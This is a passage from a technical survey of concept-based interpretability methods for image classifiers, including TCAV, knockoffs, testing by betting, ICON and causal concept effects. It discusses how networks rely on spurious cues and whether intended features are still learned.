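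In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although that class was not defined by colour. The network recognised all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so the researchers think it unlikely that the network used red. They attribute the high score to the overlap between the CAVs.

The conclusion may be right, but the accuracy doesn't establish it. Every red shape in this version is a triangle, so a network could use red instead of three corners and still make no mistakes. The high score might then be correct. Testing the network on red striped squares would distinguish the two explanations, just as shuffling positions revealed the location rule in the stars and moons.

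The recommended precaution is to compare the CAVs of related concepts before interpreting their scores. If two CAVs are very similar, a score for one concept may reflect the other, but the similarity doesn't show which concept the network uses.

### Concepts tied to a place

A convolutional layer arranges its activations in a grid, with a list of numbers for each location. Nicolson and colleagues divided CAVs into the same grid and measured the length of each piece, which indicates how much that location can contribute to the score. When the example pictures had stripes only on the left, the longer pieces were also on the left. Similarly, if every wheel in a set of example pictures were near the bottom, the resulting CAV could represent "wheel at the bottom".

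A CAV's dependence on position is a fault only if the researcher overlooks it. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left scored high, while those for the same concepts on the right often didn't differ from the null value. The scores correctly showed that position mattered to this network. Position-dependent CAVs might also be useful for studying car parts, since the car unit in InceptionV1 responds most strongly to windows above wheels. Nicolson and colleagues say that none of the three properties is a reason to stop using CAVs.

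### Plausible scores for skin lesions

All of these problems arose when Nicolson and colleagues tested a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, with an AUC of 0.91. The concepts were 12 signs that doctors look for and three possible shortcuts: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. They used 70 pictures per concept and 30 sets of random pictures.

Concept scores can give a medically sensible explanation even when the CAVs used to compute them barely represent the concepts. The linear classifiers behind the medical CAVs were right only 50 to 65 percent of the time, and guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Yet many of the scores were consistent across layers, and the irregular signs that worry doctors scored high for malignant lesions.

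Replacing the random pictures with pictures that lacked the sign raised accuracy to between 60 and 75 percent, but it also gave some signs with opposite meanings the most similar CAVs. "Regular vascular structures", for instance, had a positive similarity only with "irregular vascular structures", at 0.11. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because the two concepts had the same negative examples, and they conclude that neither set of medical scores can be interpreted.

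The similarity makes some sense because regular and irregular vessels both differ from vessel-free skin in having visible vessels. A relative CAV, which is trained to separate regular vessels from irregular ones, should remove much of what they share.

The CAVs for the possible shortcuts were more accurate, at 80 to 90 percent, but the results were still inconclusive. Rulers seemed to favour a malignant diagnosis in one layer and to count against it in another, and the two CAVs differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. The CAV for dark borders mostly reflected the top edge of the picture. Randomly flipping the example pictures made it more accurate, but it remained lopsided.

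### The choice of example pictures

The melanoma results changed with the negative examples, and the positive examples matter just as much. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether the colour orange matters to a classifier, but the only orange objects in the examples are basketballs. The CAV will separate basketballs from random pictures using any feature that helps, including round shape, black seams and players' hands. "Orange" will probably score close to 1 for the class "basketball" with all 500 random sets. The t-test would confirm that the direction is reliable, but "orange" would be the wrong label for it.

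*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021), which proposes a revised TCAV, recommends drawing equal numbers of concept pictures from each class. Pumpkins, traffic cones and goldfish would then be as common among the orange examples as basketballs. If several such sets are possible, it recommends the one whose scores vary least under the null hypothesis, so that the test misses fewer concepts that matter. Adding basketballs of other colours to the negative examples would also help.

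The CAV for a concept can change greatly with the collection of pictures used to compute it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) computed CAVs for 32 concepts in one scene-recognition network, using labelled pictures from two collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The CAVs detected their concepts well in both collections, but the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept was about 0.08. In a random sample of five concepts, the highest similarity was 0.27, for "ceiling", while the similarity for "rock" was −0.02. The researchers suspect that the CAVs differ because the collections contain different mixes of pictures. For example, dogs appear in 12 percent of the Pascal pictures and 0.5 percent of those in ADE20k.

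Low similarity doesn't prove that the TCAV scores would differ, because many directions in a large layer can separate the same pictures and some may affect a class in the same way. But it is a reason to doubt that a network has a single direction for "ceiling". The problem also affects network dissection, which labels single units by their overlap with marked regions. Of 123 units that Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled with both collections, 60 received very different labels. One was labelled a pool-table unit using ADE20k and a horse unit using Pascal.

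They advise choosing example pictures that resemble the network's training images, though few collections have the necessary labels. They also advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class they are meant to explain, but many object parts are not. "Bathroom" scored 43 for ease of recognition, "toilet" 40, "shower" 19 and "bathtub" 11, on a scale from 0 to 100 that adjusts for how common each label is. In a collection of bird photographs, the median score was 66 for species and 2 for labelled attributes of the birds.

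If a network is worse at detecting bathtubs than bathrooms, it probably doesn't recognise a bathroom by first confidently identifying the bathtub. The comparison somewhat favours the scene classes, because all the network's layers were trained to predict them, while the concepts were detected by a simple classifier using features the network had already learned. Several unreliable part detectors could also identify a scene reliably when combined.

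### Cues that nobody has named

Even a perfect CAV can test only the concept it was built to represent. If a researcher tests wrists and finger joints on a network that relies on a hospital's label, each score may be accurate, but none will reveal this reliance.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of how serious this problem is. The researchers, who included Been Kim, the lead on TCAV, planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds.

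To confirm that a network relied on the cue, researchers added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on it if more than 85 percent of those images moved to the cue's class. Comparison networks had to stay below 10 percent for every cue and class.

For bone age, they fitted CAVs 100 times for each of six anatomical concepts, using X-rays that a radiologist had labelled. They then tested the planted cues as concepts too:

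- When they named the tag or the stripes, TCAV revealed that the network relied on them.
- When they named the blur, TCAV usually failed to reveal it.
- When they tested only the anatomical concepts, the scores didn't differ significantly between networks with and without a planted cue.

The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the anatomical scores were identical, but it gives a user no warning. However, TCAV didn't flag the cues in networks that didn't use them, whereas saliency maps often highlighted the tag even when the network didn't use it.

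The researchers also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
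| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only the people who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the flawed model. Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the model's rating from 4 to 3, which suggests that people had some doubts but did not identify the flaw.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations may contain useful information that people can't see. For each of three planted cues, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a separate classifier on the explanations of 140 of these networks to predict whether a network relied on the cue, and tested it on the other 60. On images of simple shapes, the classifier was right 71 to 74 percent of the time with a method that extracts concepts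 from the network and 80 to 89 percent with lists of influential training images, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

This shows that the information exists, but the classifier had learned from 70 networks with the cue it was looking for. An auditor who has only one network and doesn't suspect a shortcut has no such examples. The concept method was also less accurate on images from the affected class that lacked the cue, where it was right only 62 to 65 percent of the time.

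Another remedy is to let software propose the concepts. Some methods cut images into segments and group the similar ones. Adebayo and colleagues expect these methods would find a hospital tag but not a blur. Janizek and colleagues made the list of candidate concepts much longer by testing 20,000 English words, but such a list would still omit cues that no common word describes, such as a particular JPEG compression setting.

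## Can a test limit false alarms and separate concepts that occur together?

Janizek and colleagues compare their test of 20,000 English words to genome-wide screens, which test a very large number of genetic variants at once. The Bonferroni correction they used makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also makes weaker effects easy to miss. A more lenient standard limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong findings among the concepts declared important. With a limit of 0.1, a list of 50 findings would typically contain at most about five wrong ones.

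Neither standard separates concepts that occur together. If sticks often appear in photographs of dogs, the association between "stick" and the prediction "dog" is real, and it will pass any cut-off given enough photographs.

### Marginal and conditional importance

The stick example comes from *Testing Semantic Importance via Betting* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024). A concept is marginally important if its score alone carries information about the prediction. It is conditionally important if its score carries information that the other concepts on the list do not. "Stick" may be marginally important for "dog" but add no information beyond "tail" and "paws".

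Suppose 100 of 200 photographs show a tail and paws. The network classifies 80 percent of these and 10 percent of the rest as "dog", whether or not they also show a stick. Sticks appear in 40 of the photographs with a tail and paws and in 10 of the others. The network therefore classifies 33 of the 50 photographs with a stick (66 percent) and 57 of the 150 without one (38 percent) as "dog". This difference disappears if the comparison includes only photographs with a tail and paws, or only photographs without them.

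The result depends on which concepts are on the list. Without "tail" and "paws", "stick" would still seem important. But if the list includes both "paws" and "feet", neither may add information beyond the other, so a conditional test could rate both as unimportant even though the network relies on what they have in common.

### Knockoffs

Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, combine conditional importance with a limit on the false discovery rate. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a concept's scores that meets two conditions:

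- Swapping any of the concepts with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the scores unchanged. The knockoff of "stick" is therefore as strongly correlated with "tail" as the real "stick" is.
- The procedure that generates the knockoffs doesn't use the labels, so a knockoff carries no information about the label beyond what the real concepts carry.

A linear model then predicts the label from the real scores and the knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. Each concept receives the statistic

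*W* = |weight of the real concept| − |weight of its knockoff|.

A large positive *W* is evidence that the concept matters. If a concept adds nothing to the others, the model has no reason to prefer it to its knockoff, so *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of concepts with *W* ≤ −*t* therefore gives an estimate of how many unimportant concepts have *W* ≥ *t*. The method selects every concept with *W* ≥ *t*, using the smallest threshold *t* for which

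(1 + number of concepts with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of concepts with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*,

where *q* is the permitted false discovery rate.

Suppose eight concepts have *W* values of 5, 4, 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 0.8 and −1, and *q* is 0.2.

| Threshold *t* | Concepts with *W* ≥ *t* | Concepts with *W* ≤ −*t* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
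| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The smallest threshold that works is 1.5, which selects six concepts. Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method must select at least five concepts at *q* = 0.2, or at least ten at *q* = 0.1, if it selects any. It is therefore poorly suited to a classifier that depends on only two or three concepts.

Xu and colleagues tested whether knockoffs keep to the error limit, using concept scores from 202,599 photographs of faces. They generated artificial labels from a few randomly chosen concepts, so they knew which concepts determined the labels. Knockoffs kept the false discovery rate below the permitted 0.1. The rate exceeded that limit in most cases when they instead selected every concept with a non-zero weight in a penalised linear model.

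With real labels, however, the method selected more than 80 percent of the concepts. It counts a concept as unimportant only if the concept's weight in the best linear prediction is exactly zero, and almost everything a network learns from labelled images has some link to the label. The selections may therefore have been correct by the method's definition but of little use as an explanation. A t-test with 500 runs has the same weakness, because it can detect a negligible effect.

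To fix this, the researchers penalised the classifier during training for using many concepts. On handwritten digits in six colours, the original method selected features for colour and brightness as well as for the digit's shape and width. With the penalty, it still selected those for shape and width but not those for colour and brightness. The penalty requires training a new classifier, so it doesn't help someone auditing an existing one.

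The method also tests the link between concepts and the true label, not the link between concepts and the network's prediction. Xu and colleagues applied it to concept-based classifiers, which predict the label from concept scores with a linear model, so the two links are closely related. In an ordinary network they can differ, because a concept may predict the label without the network using it. For gender in the photographs of faces, the method often selected "no beard" and "wearing earrings", but also "young" and "blond hair". Xu and colleagues consider the last two unimportant to people but suggest that the model may rely on them. However, the method may have selected them simply because they help predict gender in this collection.

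Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, later applied knockoffs to 512 sparse autoencoder features from a small language model, using a task of recognising positive and negative text. At a permitted false discovery rate of 0.1, the method selected 129 features, about a quarter. The guarantee relies on a Gaussian approximation to the distribution of the features, so many of the 129 could be wrong if the approximation is poor.

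### Testing by betting

Teneggi and Sulam test the predictions of an existing network. They use models such as CLIP, whose text encoder turns the word "stick" into a direction in the same space as the image's activations. An image's score for "stick" measures how closely its activations align with that direction. They consider three null hypotheses for each concept:

- **Global:** across all images, the concept's score is independent of the prediction.
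- **Global conditional:** across all images, the concept's score carries no information about the prediction beyond the scores of the other concepts.
- **Local conditional:** for one image and a chosen set of its other concept scores, adding this concept's score makes no difference to the distribution of predictions. To test this, they sample activations that share the image's scores for, say, "tail" and "paws", sample others that also share its score for "stick", and compare the network's predictions.

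Each test is a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The global conditional test for "stick" works like this:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Choose what fraction of the wealth to bet, before looking at the next image.
3. Record the network's prediction for that image and all its concept scores.
4. Make a copy of this record in which a random "stick" score replaces the real one. Draw it from the scores that are typical of images with the same "tail", "paws" and other scores.
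5. Use the earlier rounds to build a function that should give real records higher values than altered ones. The payoff is positive if it does so this time and negative if it does the opposite.
6. Update the wealth and repeat.

If *K* is the wealth, *v* the fraction and *κ* the payoff, which lies between −1 and 1, the update in round *t* is

*K*ₜ = *K*ₜ₋₁ × (1 + *v*ₜ*κ*ₜ).

If "stick" adds nothing, the real and altered records are interchangeable and the game is fair. A bettor who starts a fair game with a wealth of 1 ever reaches 1/*α* with probability at most *α*. The researcher rejects the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 1/*α*, which is 20 for *α* = 0.05. Checking the result after every image doesn't raise the false alarm rate, as it would with an ordinary t-test.

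Teneggi and Sulam also rank concepts by the number of rounds before rejection, treating those rejected earlier as more important. Wealth that grows by 10 percent a round reaches 20 after 32 rounds (1.1³² ≈ 21.1), while wealth that grows by 5 percent needs 62 (1.05⁶² ≈ 20.6). Real gains fluctuate, and the researchers leave guarantees about the rejection times of these tests to future work. A quick rejection means that the dependence is easy to detect, but removing the concept may still change the prediction only slightly.

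To limit the false discovery rate among *m* concepts, the test uses a threshold of *m*/*α* for the first concept, *m*/(2*α*) for the second, *m*/(3*α*) for the third, and so on. With 20 concepts and *α* = 0.05, the first concept must reach 400, the second 200 and the third about 133. At a steady gain of 10 percent per round, reaching 400 takes 63 rounds, compared with 32 for the unadjusted threshold of 1/*α* = 20.

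Teneggi and Sulam checked the conditional test on a network that counts coloured digits in pictures. They arranged the pictures so that the number of blue zeros affected the number of red threes only through the number of green fives. When the test accounted for the other counts, it flagged blue zeros no more often than its error limit allowed. With only 100 pictures, though, it ranked the irrelevant blue twos above the green fives. A simpler version of the test, which can detect only some kinds of dependence, almost never flagged anything, so a test that limits false alarms can still miss concepts that matter.

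### Directions at right angles to the classifier

With a linear classifier, a step along a concept's direction leaves the class score unchanged if that direction is at right angles to the classifier's weights, so the TCAV sensitivity is zero. Teneggi and Sulam prove that the prediction can still depend on the concept in this case.

Suppose the "dog" score is the activation *a* and the "stick" score is a different activation, *b*. Their directions are at right angles, but if photographs with a high *b* usually have a high *a* too, the stick score predicts the dog score. The scores can also be dependent without being correlated. For example, if the squares of an image's activations add up to 1, a *b* of 0.9 means that *a* must lie between about −0.44 and 0.44.

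A concept at right angles can also matter in a stronger sense. Adding a stick to the photograph might change both *a* and *b*, because the earlier layers don't have to represent the stick only along the direction named after it. But *a* and *b* could also be dependent only because dogs and sticks appear together. The global test detects dependence in both cases and doesn't distinguish between them.

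### Results on photographs

Teneggi and Sulam ran their tests on eight vision-language models and three collections of images. The table compares the tests with a concept bottleneck model, here a linear classifier trained on the concept scores. The size of the classifier's weights measures each concept's importance. Agreement is the similarity between the rankings that a method produces for different models. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the fraction of selected concepts that belong to the animal with the fraction of the animal's concepts that the method selected.

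| Method | Agreement, Imagenette (a subset of ImageNet) | Agreement, AwA2 (animals) | F1 score, AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global test | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Global conditional test | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Local conditional test | 0.59 | not run | not run |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

The bottleneck model was also less accurate than the networks, at 95.9 against 99.0 percent on Imagenette and 95.1 against 99.5 percent on AwA2. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs with labels for attributes such as an orange bill, the local test had an agreement of 0.82 and an F1 score of 0.93.

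These F1 scores measure whether the selected concepts are present in the animal, not whether the network uses them, so a test that correctly identified a shortcut such as "grass" would score lower. The 0.93 is also higher because the researchers used the human attribute labels in the test itself as well as to score it. The agreement between models is more informative, though models trained on similar photographs could share a shortcut.

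As with the knockoffs, most concepts in the animal collection passed the global test, so Teneggi and Sulam counted only the ten highest-ranked ones as important. Fewer concepts passed the conditional test, and those that did took longer. The local test can also pick out a concept that matters only in some images. "Fishing" was important for a photograph of an English springer in water, though it may be unimportant for the breed in general.

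The limit on false alarms depends on drawing realistic replacement scores. The researchers knew the exact distribution in the digit experiment but had to estimate it for photographs. If the replacement "stick" scores are slightly unrealistic for images with a tail and paws, the bettor can exploit that flaw and reject the null hypothesis even though sticks add no information.

The error limit also does not cover whether the concepts are named correctly. Like a CAV, the direction that CLIP's text encoder gives for "orange bill" may represent something else, such as whole birds of species with orange bills. Teneggi and Sulam acknowledge that a model may represent a user's concepts poorly.

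### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

ICON, the method that Rane and colleagues published in August 2026, handles correlated concepts differently. It analyzes all the listed concepts and the true outcome together, and estimates what share of the variation in a layer's activations belongs to each. When two concepts could explain the same variation, ICON assigns all of it to the stronger one. It reports the share that no concept explains separately, which can be a sign that the list is incomplete. ICON gives no p-value or guaranteed error rate, so the evidence for it comes from experiments.

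In one of these, Rane and colleagues pasted a microscope lens into photographs of skin lesions. They audited a network that had never seen the lens in training, using test images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's share for the lens stayed below 1 percent in the last two layers. The score from a linear probe rose with the correlation, to as much as 12 percent of the total for all concepts. When the researchers trained networks with the lens in 0 to 90 percent of the melanoma images, ICON's share for the lens in the final output rose from about 0 to 43 percent.

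They also audited a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan. ICON attributed about 77 percent of the variation in the output to age and left about 22 percent unexplained. The probe ranked employment status, sex and household income among its top concepts. Rane and colleagues then tested eight concepts that one or both methods had ranked highly, checking each for conditional independence given age and the other seven. (*Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* (2024) describes how to run such tests on images by first turning each image into a list of features.) Three concepts were significant, and they were ICON's top three after age. The match is slightly less clear because blood pressure, with a p-value of 0.0065, missed the corrected cut-off of 0.00625.

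In another case, a network that distinguished binge drinkers from other people was right 60 percent of the time, and ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53 percent, close to guessing. The probe also ranked sex highly, but it ranked several health-related concepts highly as well.

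ICON's rule for shared variation reduces false alarms, but if a network uses both of two correlated concepts, the rule may understate the importance of the weaker one. ICON also assumes that the layer represents concepts linearly. Rane and colleagues recommend checking its findings with tests on shifted data or conditional independence tests.

### Changing the concept in the image

All the methods so far rely on images as they are. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, instead measure what happens when a concept appears or disappears and everything else stays the same. Their example is a network that recognises bicycles in a collection where bicycles and cars usually appear together. If editing out the cars leaves the bicycle score unchanged, cars have no effect, however strong the correlation. They define the effect of a concept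 *C* on a network's output *f*(*I*) for an image *I* as

CaCE = average of *f*(*I*) when one sets *C* to present − average of *f*(*I*) when one sets *C* to absent.

The important word is "sets". Comparing photographs that happen to contain cars with photographs that don't would bring back the correlation.

Goyal and colleagues tested this on images they could generate. In one set, a network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the bars were red or green. In another, it had to tell bathrooms from showers, and some pictures had an object pasted in. The researchers varied how often the colour or object appeared in each class. They found the true effect of the colour or object by changing only that concept in every image.

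| Images | Share with the concept in each class | True effect | Estimate from generated images | Difference without intervention | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, colour red | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, colour red | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scenes, pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Scenes, pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

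In the first row, the network ignored colour, the available shortcut, yet the TCAV score suggested that colour had an influence. A TCAV score is based on counting signs, so its size isn't comparable with the other columns, but 0.76 is still misleading when the true effect is zero. Goyal and colleagues also report that they had to choose two easily confused kinds of room, because networks ignored the pasted object when the scenes were easy to tell apart.

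Nobody can compute the true effect for ordinary photographs, so the researchers trained an image generator to produce pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept. The estimates in the table come from this generator. A second version, which edits a given photograph instead of generating both pictures, was much less accurate for the strongly biased sets, with 0.30 for the bars and 0.35 for the scenes.

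A generator can also learn the correlation it is supposed to remove, and add a car whenever someone requests a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues therefore propose checking the estimates in two ways: changing the class itself should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless random label should have almost none. On coloured digits, changing the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2, and changing the random label had an effect of 0.003. Failing either check is a reason to distrust the estimates, which may still be wrong even if both checks pass.

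### Image editors and automated searches

Image generators have improved greatly since 2019. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) use an agent built on a language model to run the experiments. The agent proposes a cue, edits or generates images to test it, and revises its hypothesis if the classifier's scores don't match. With this method, they found that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, a detector used in research on driving, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. The user doesn't need to supply a list of concepts, but the agent will tend to propose cues that are plausible according to its language model.

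Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 artificial classifiers with known cues. Each combined an object detector with a second detector that lowered the score when a chosen attribute was missing. The agent's descriptions predicted the classifiers' behaviour better than those of agents that didn't revise their conclusions. In a smaller test with two attributes, the agent found both cues in 80 percent of cases when the classifier required both, but in only 20 percent when either one was enough. It probably stopped searching after finding one. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a current model might do better.

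An edit can change more than intended. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes an editing method that changed hair colour, gender and makeup together, because the classifier had learned from photographs in which they were correlated. The paper's own method moves along one concept direction at a time. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) automatically checks edits made with the image editors FLUX.2 and Gemini Image. Software marks the region that should change, and the edit passes only if the picture changes enough inside that region and very little outside it.

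Even a well-placed edit can leave traces of the object it removes. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) erased objects from photographs to test whether vision-language models would still report them because of the surroundings. An object detector still found the erased object in 20 of 100 edited images, perhaps because of a shadow. Leaving those images out lowered the average measured reliance on context from 0.274 to 0.228 but hardly changed the ranking of the 30 models. The study also included placebo edits, which repainted a patch of background as large as the object, so that a reaction to the repainting would not be mistaken for a reaction to the missing object.

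Other researchers look for the smallest edit that changes the classifier's answer. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a generator that lets users switch concepts on and off while preserving the rest of the image and the correlations between features. These edits can show what would have put a particular image in a different class, but they don't measure a concept's average effect. An edit that preserves correlations may also change several concepts together.

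### When the tests disagree

The tests can give different answers about the same concept and all be correct. The table shows this for three imaginary dog classifiers, assuming that the concept scores are accurate and that "grass" is the only other concept on the list.

| What the network uses, and how the photographs look | Does "stick" predict the output? (global test) | Does it add anything to "grass"? (conditional test) | Does erasing the stick change the output? (intervention) |
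|---|---|---|---|
| Sticks, which often appear without grass | yes | yes | yes |
| Grass, which often appears with sticks | yes | no | no |
| Sticks, which appear exactly when grass does | yes | no | yes |

In the last row, you can tell from the "grass" score whether there is a stick, so separating the two takes an edited photograph, not more ordinary ones. Knockoffs computed with the true labels would give the same result for all networks tested on the same photographs and concept scores, because the calculation doesn't use the networks' predictions.

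The last row resembles the case of cars and wheels. Almost every photograph of a car shows wheels, so "wheel" may add little to "car body" and "window" in a conditional test even if the network depends on wheels. Erasing the wheels would be more informative, but a car without wheels is an unusual picture, and the score might drop for that reason. A researcher could compare the drop with the effect of erasing an equally large piece of the door.

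## Does a network that uses a shortcut also learn the feature people use?

If erasing a car's wheels leaves the car score unchanged, the classifier's decision doesn't depend on them. The network may still contain a good wheel detector whose output the last layer doesn't use. Researchers look for such a detector by training a linear probe or fitting a new last layer. The two methods are much the same, because the last layer of most classifiers is itself linear. Both show only that a feature can be decoded from the network, not that the original classifier's decision depends on it.

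### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, worked with Waterbirds, where about 95 percent of the training birds appear over matching scenery. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and scenery. Their procedure was:

1. Take a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and train all of it on Waterbirds in the ordinary way.
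2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. From labelled images held back from training, draw equal numbers of all four combinations.
4. Fit a new last layer to these images, with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights to zero.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination is in training, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent. The lower layers had not changed, so they must already have contained enough information to tell the birds apart.

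Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks, without retraining them, on images of birds cut out and placed on a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Training images | Tested on birds over scenery | Tested on birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery matches the bird half the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Scenery matches 95 percent of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Scenery always matches | 38.4 | 94.0 |
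| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row was trained without any pictures of birds over the wrong scenery, yet it classified birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the other networks did. It evidently used the bird, but the background outweighed it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the class scores for a picture are roughly the scores for the bird alone plus the scores for the background alone. If a water bird contributes +2 towards "water bird" and a forest contributes −3, the total is −1 and the network answers wrongly, even though the bird's contribution favours the correct answer.

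The network may have learned very little of this from Waterbirds. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a last layer to an ImageNet network that had never been trained on Waterbirds, and it reached 88.2 percent accuracy on the worst group. ImageNet contains many birds, so the result is better evidence about pretraining than about what a network learns while a shortcut is available. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning. On their other image collections, further training did improve the features.

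Kirichenko and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. They trained small networks, without pretraining, on pictures with a handwritten digit above a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in 99 percent of the training images, the vehicle could be decoded from the network's features almost as accurately as a network trained only on vehicles could recognise it.

### Shape in networks that go by texture

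*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar result for shape. On pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as the cat with elephant skin, an AlexNet chose shape in 37.5 percent of the answers that matched either one, and a ResNet-50 in 28.4 percent. Yet a linear classifier could identify the shape from their last convolutional layers with 77.9 and 66.2 percent accuracy, respectively, where guessing would get 6.25 percent. Shape became harder to decode in AlexNet's later layers, so the network seems to discard some shape information before classifying the image.

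Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, tried to recover whole silhouettes from a frozen ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They trained three small layers on top of it to mark which pixels belonged to an object. The average overlap with the true silhouettes (IoU) was 79.8 percent, compared with 82.2 percent when they trained the entire network for this task. On photographs repainted with other textures, the overlap fell to 45.7 percent. When the added layers also had to name each pixel's class, the overlap was 61.6 percent on ordinary photographs and 8.5 percent on repainted ones. Training the added layers on ordinary photographs may account for part of both drops, but the silhouettes clearly depended on texture.

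A feature can be decodable from a network that never learned it, because even an untrained network passes on much of what is in the image. These numbers should therefore be compared with results from an untrained network. With random weights, the same silhouette test gave 58.0 percent. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used pictures of large letters made up of small ones. They could decode both the large and the small letter from an untrained AlexNet more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 4.3 percent for guessing.

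Reweighting is not always enough. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on repainted images, the network classified images by shape 34.0 percent of the time, up from 21.4 percent but far below the 81 percent of a network trained entirely on such images. The lower layers apparently lacked some of the information a shape-based classifier needs, or held it in a form that a linear layer couldn't use.

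The probe itself can also favour the shortcut. Linear classifiers usually find the smallest weights that separate the classes, which favours features that vary widely. Suppose a spurious feature is five times as large as the intended one. A weight of 0.2 on it then has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the intended feature, but its squared size is 0.04 instead of 1. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) remove this advantage by whitening the activations, which means rescaling them so that all directions vary equally and none are correlated. In simulations with fewer noise features than training examples, whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy even on the worst group. The method doesn't require labels for the shortcut. Whitening can also inflate directions that contain only noise, so they use a corrected estimate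 of the variances.

### When an easy cue suppresses a hard one

Sometimes the intended feature is missing. Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet on images of coloured shapes in which both colour and shape always matched the label. After training, colour was almost perfectly decodable. Shape was much less decodable, and in some layers it was less decodable than before training.

In their starkest case, a small network received lists of ones and zeros, instead of images, that contained two cues. A weighted sum of the inputs could extract the easy cue, but no weighted sum could extract the hard one. The hard cue was right 90 percent of the time. When the easy cue was right 80 percent of the time, the network already relied on it more, and linear probes could no longer reliably decode the hard cue. Non-linear probes did little better, so the information was not simply stored in a form that linear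 probes miss.

In pictures combining a digit with a vehicle, Shah and colleagues found that networks ignored the vehicle when the digit always predicted the label. Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed this and found that the vehicle could not be decoded well either, unless the digit was wrong in about one image per hundred. When they replaced the vehicle with an item of clothing or a second digit, which are easier to learn, it remained decodable even if the first digit was always right. Suppression therefore depends on both how reliable the easy cue is and how much harder the other one is to learn. *Freeze then Train* (2022) adds the theoretical condition that ordinary training learns the intended feature only if that feature predicts the label with much less noise than the spurious one.

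One sensible feature could suppress another in the same way. A network that has learned to recognise car bodies may gain little from also learning to recognise wheels.

### Balancing the groups

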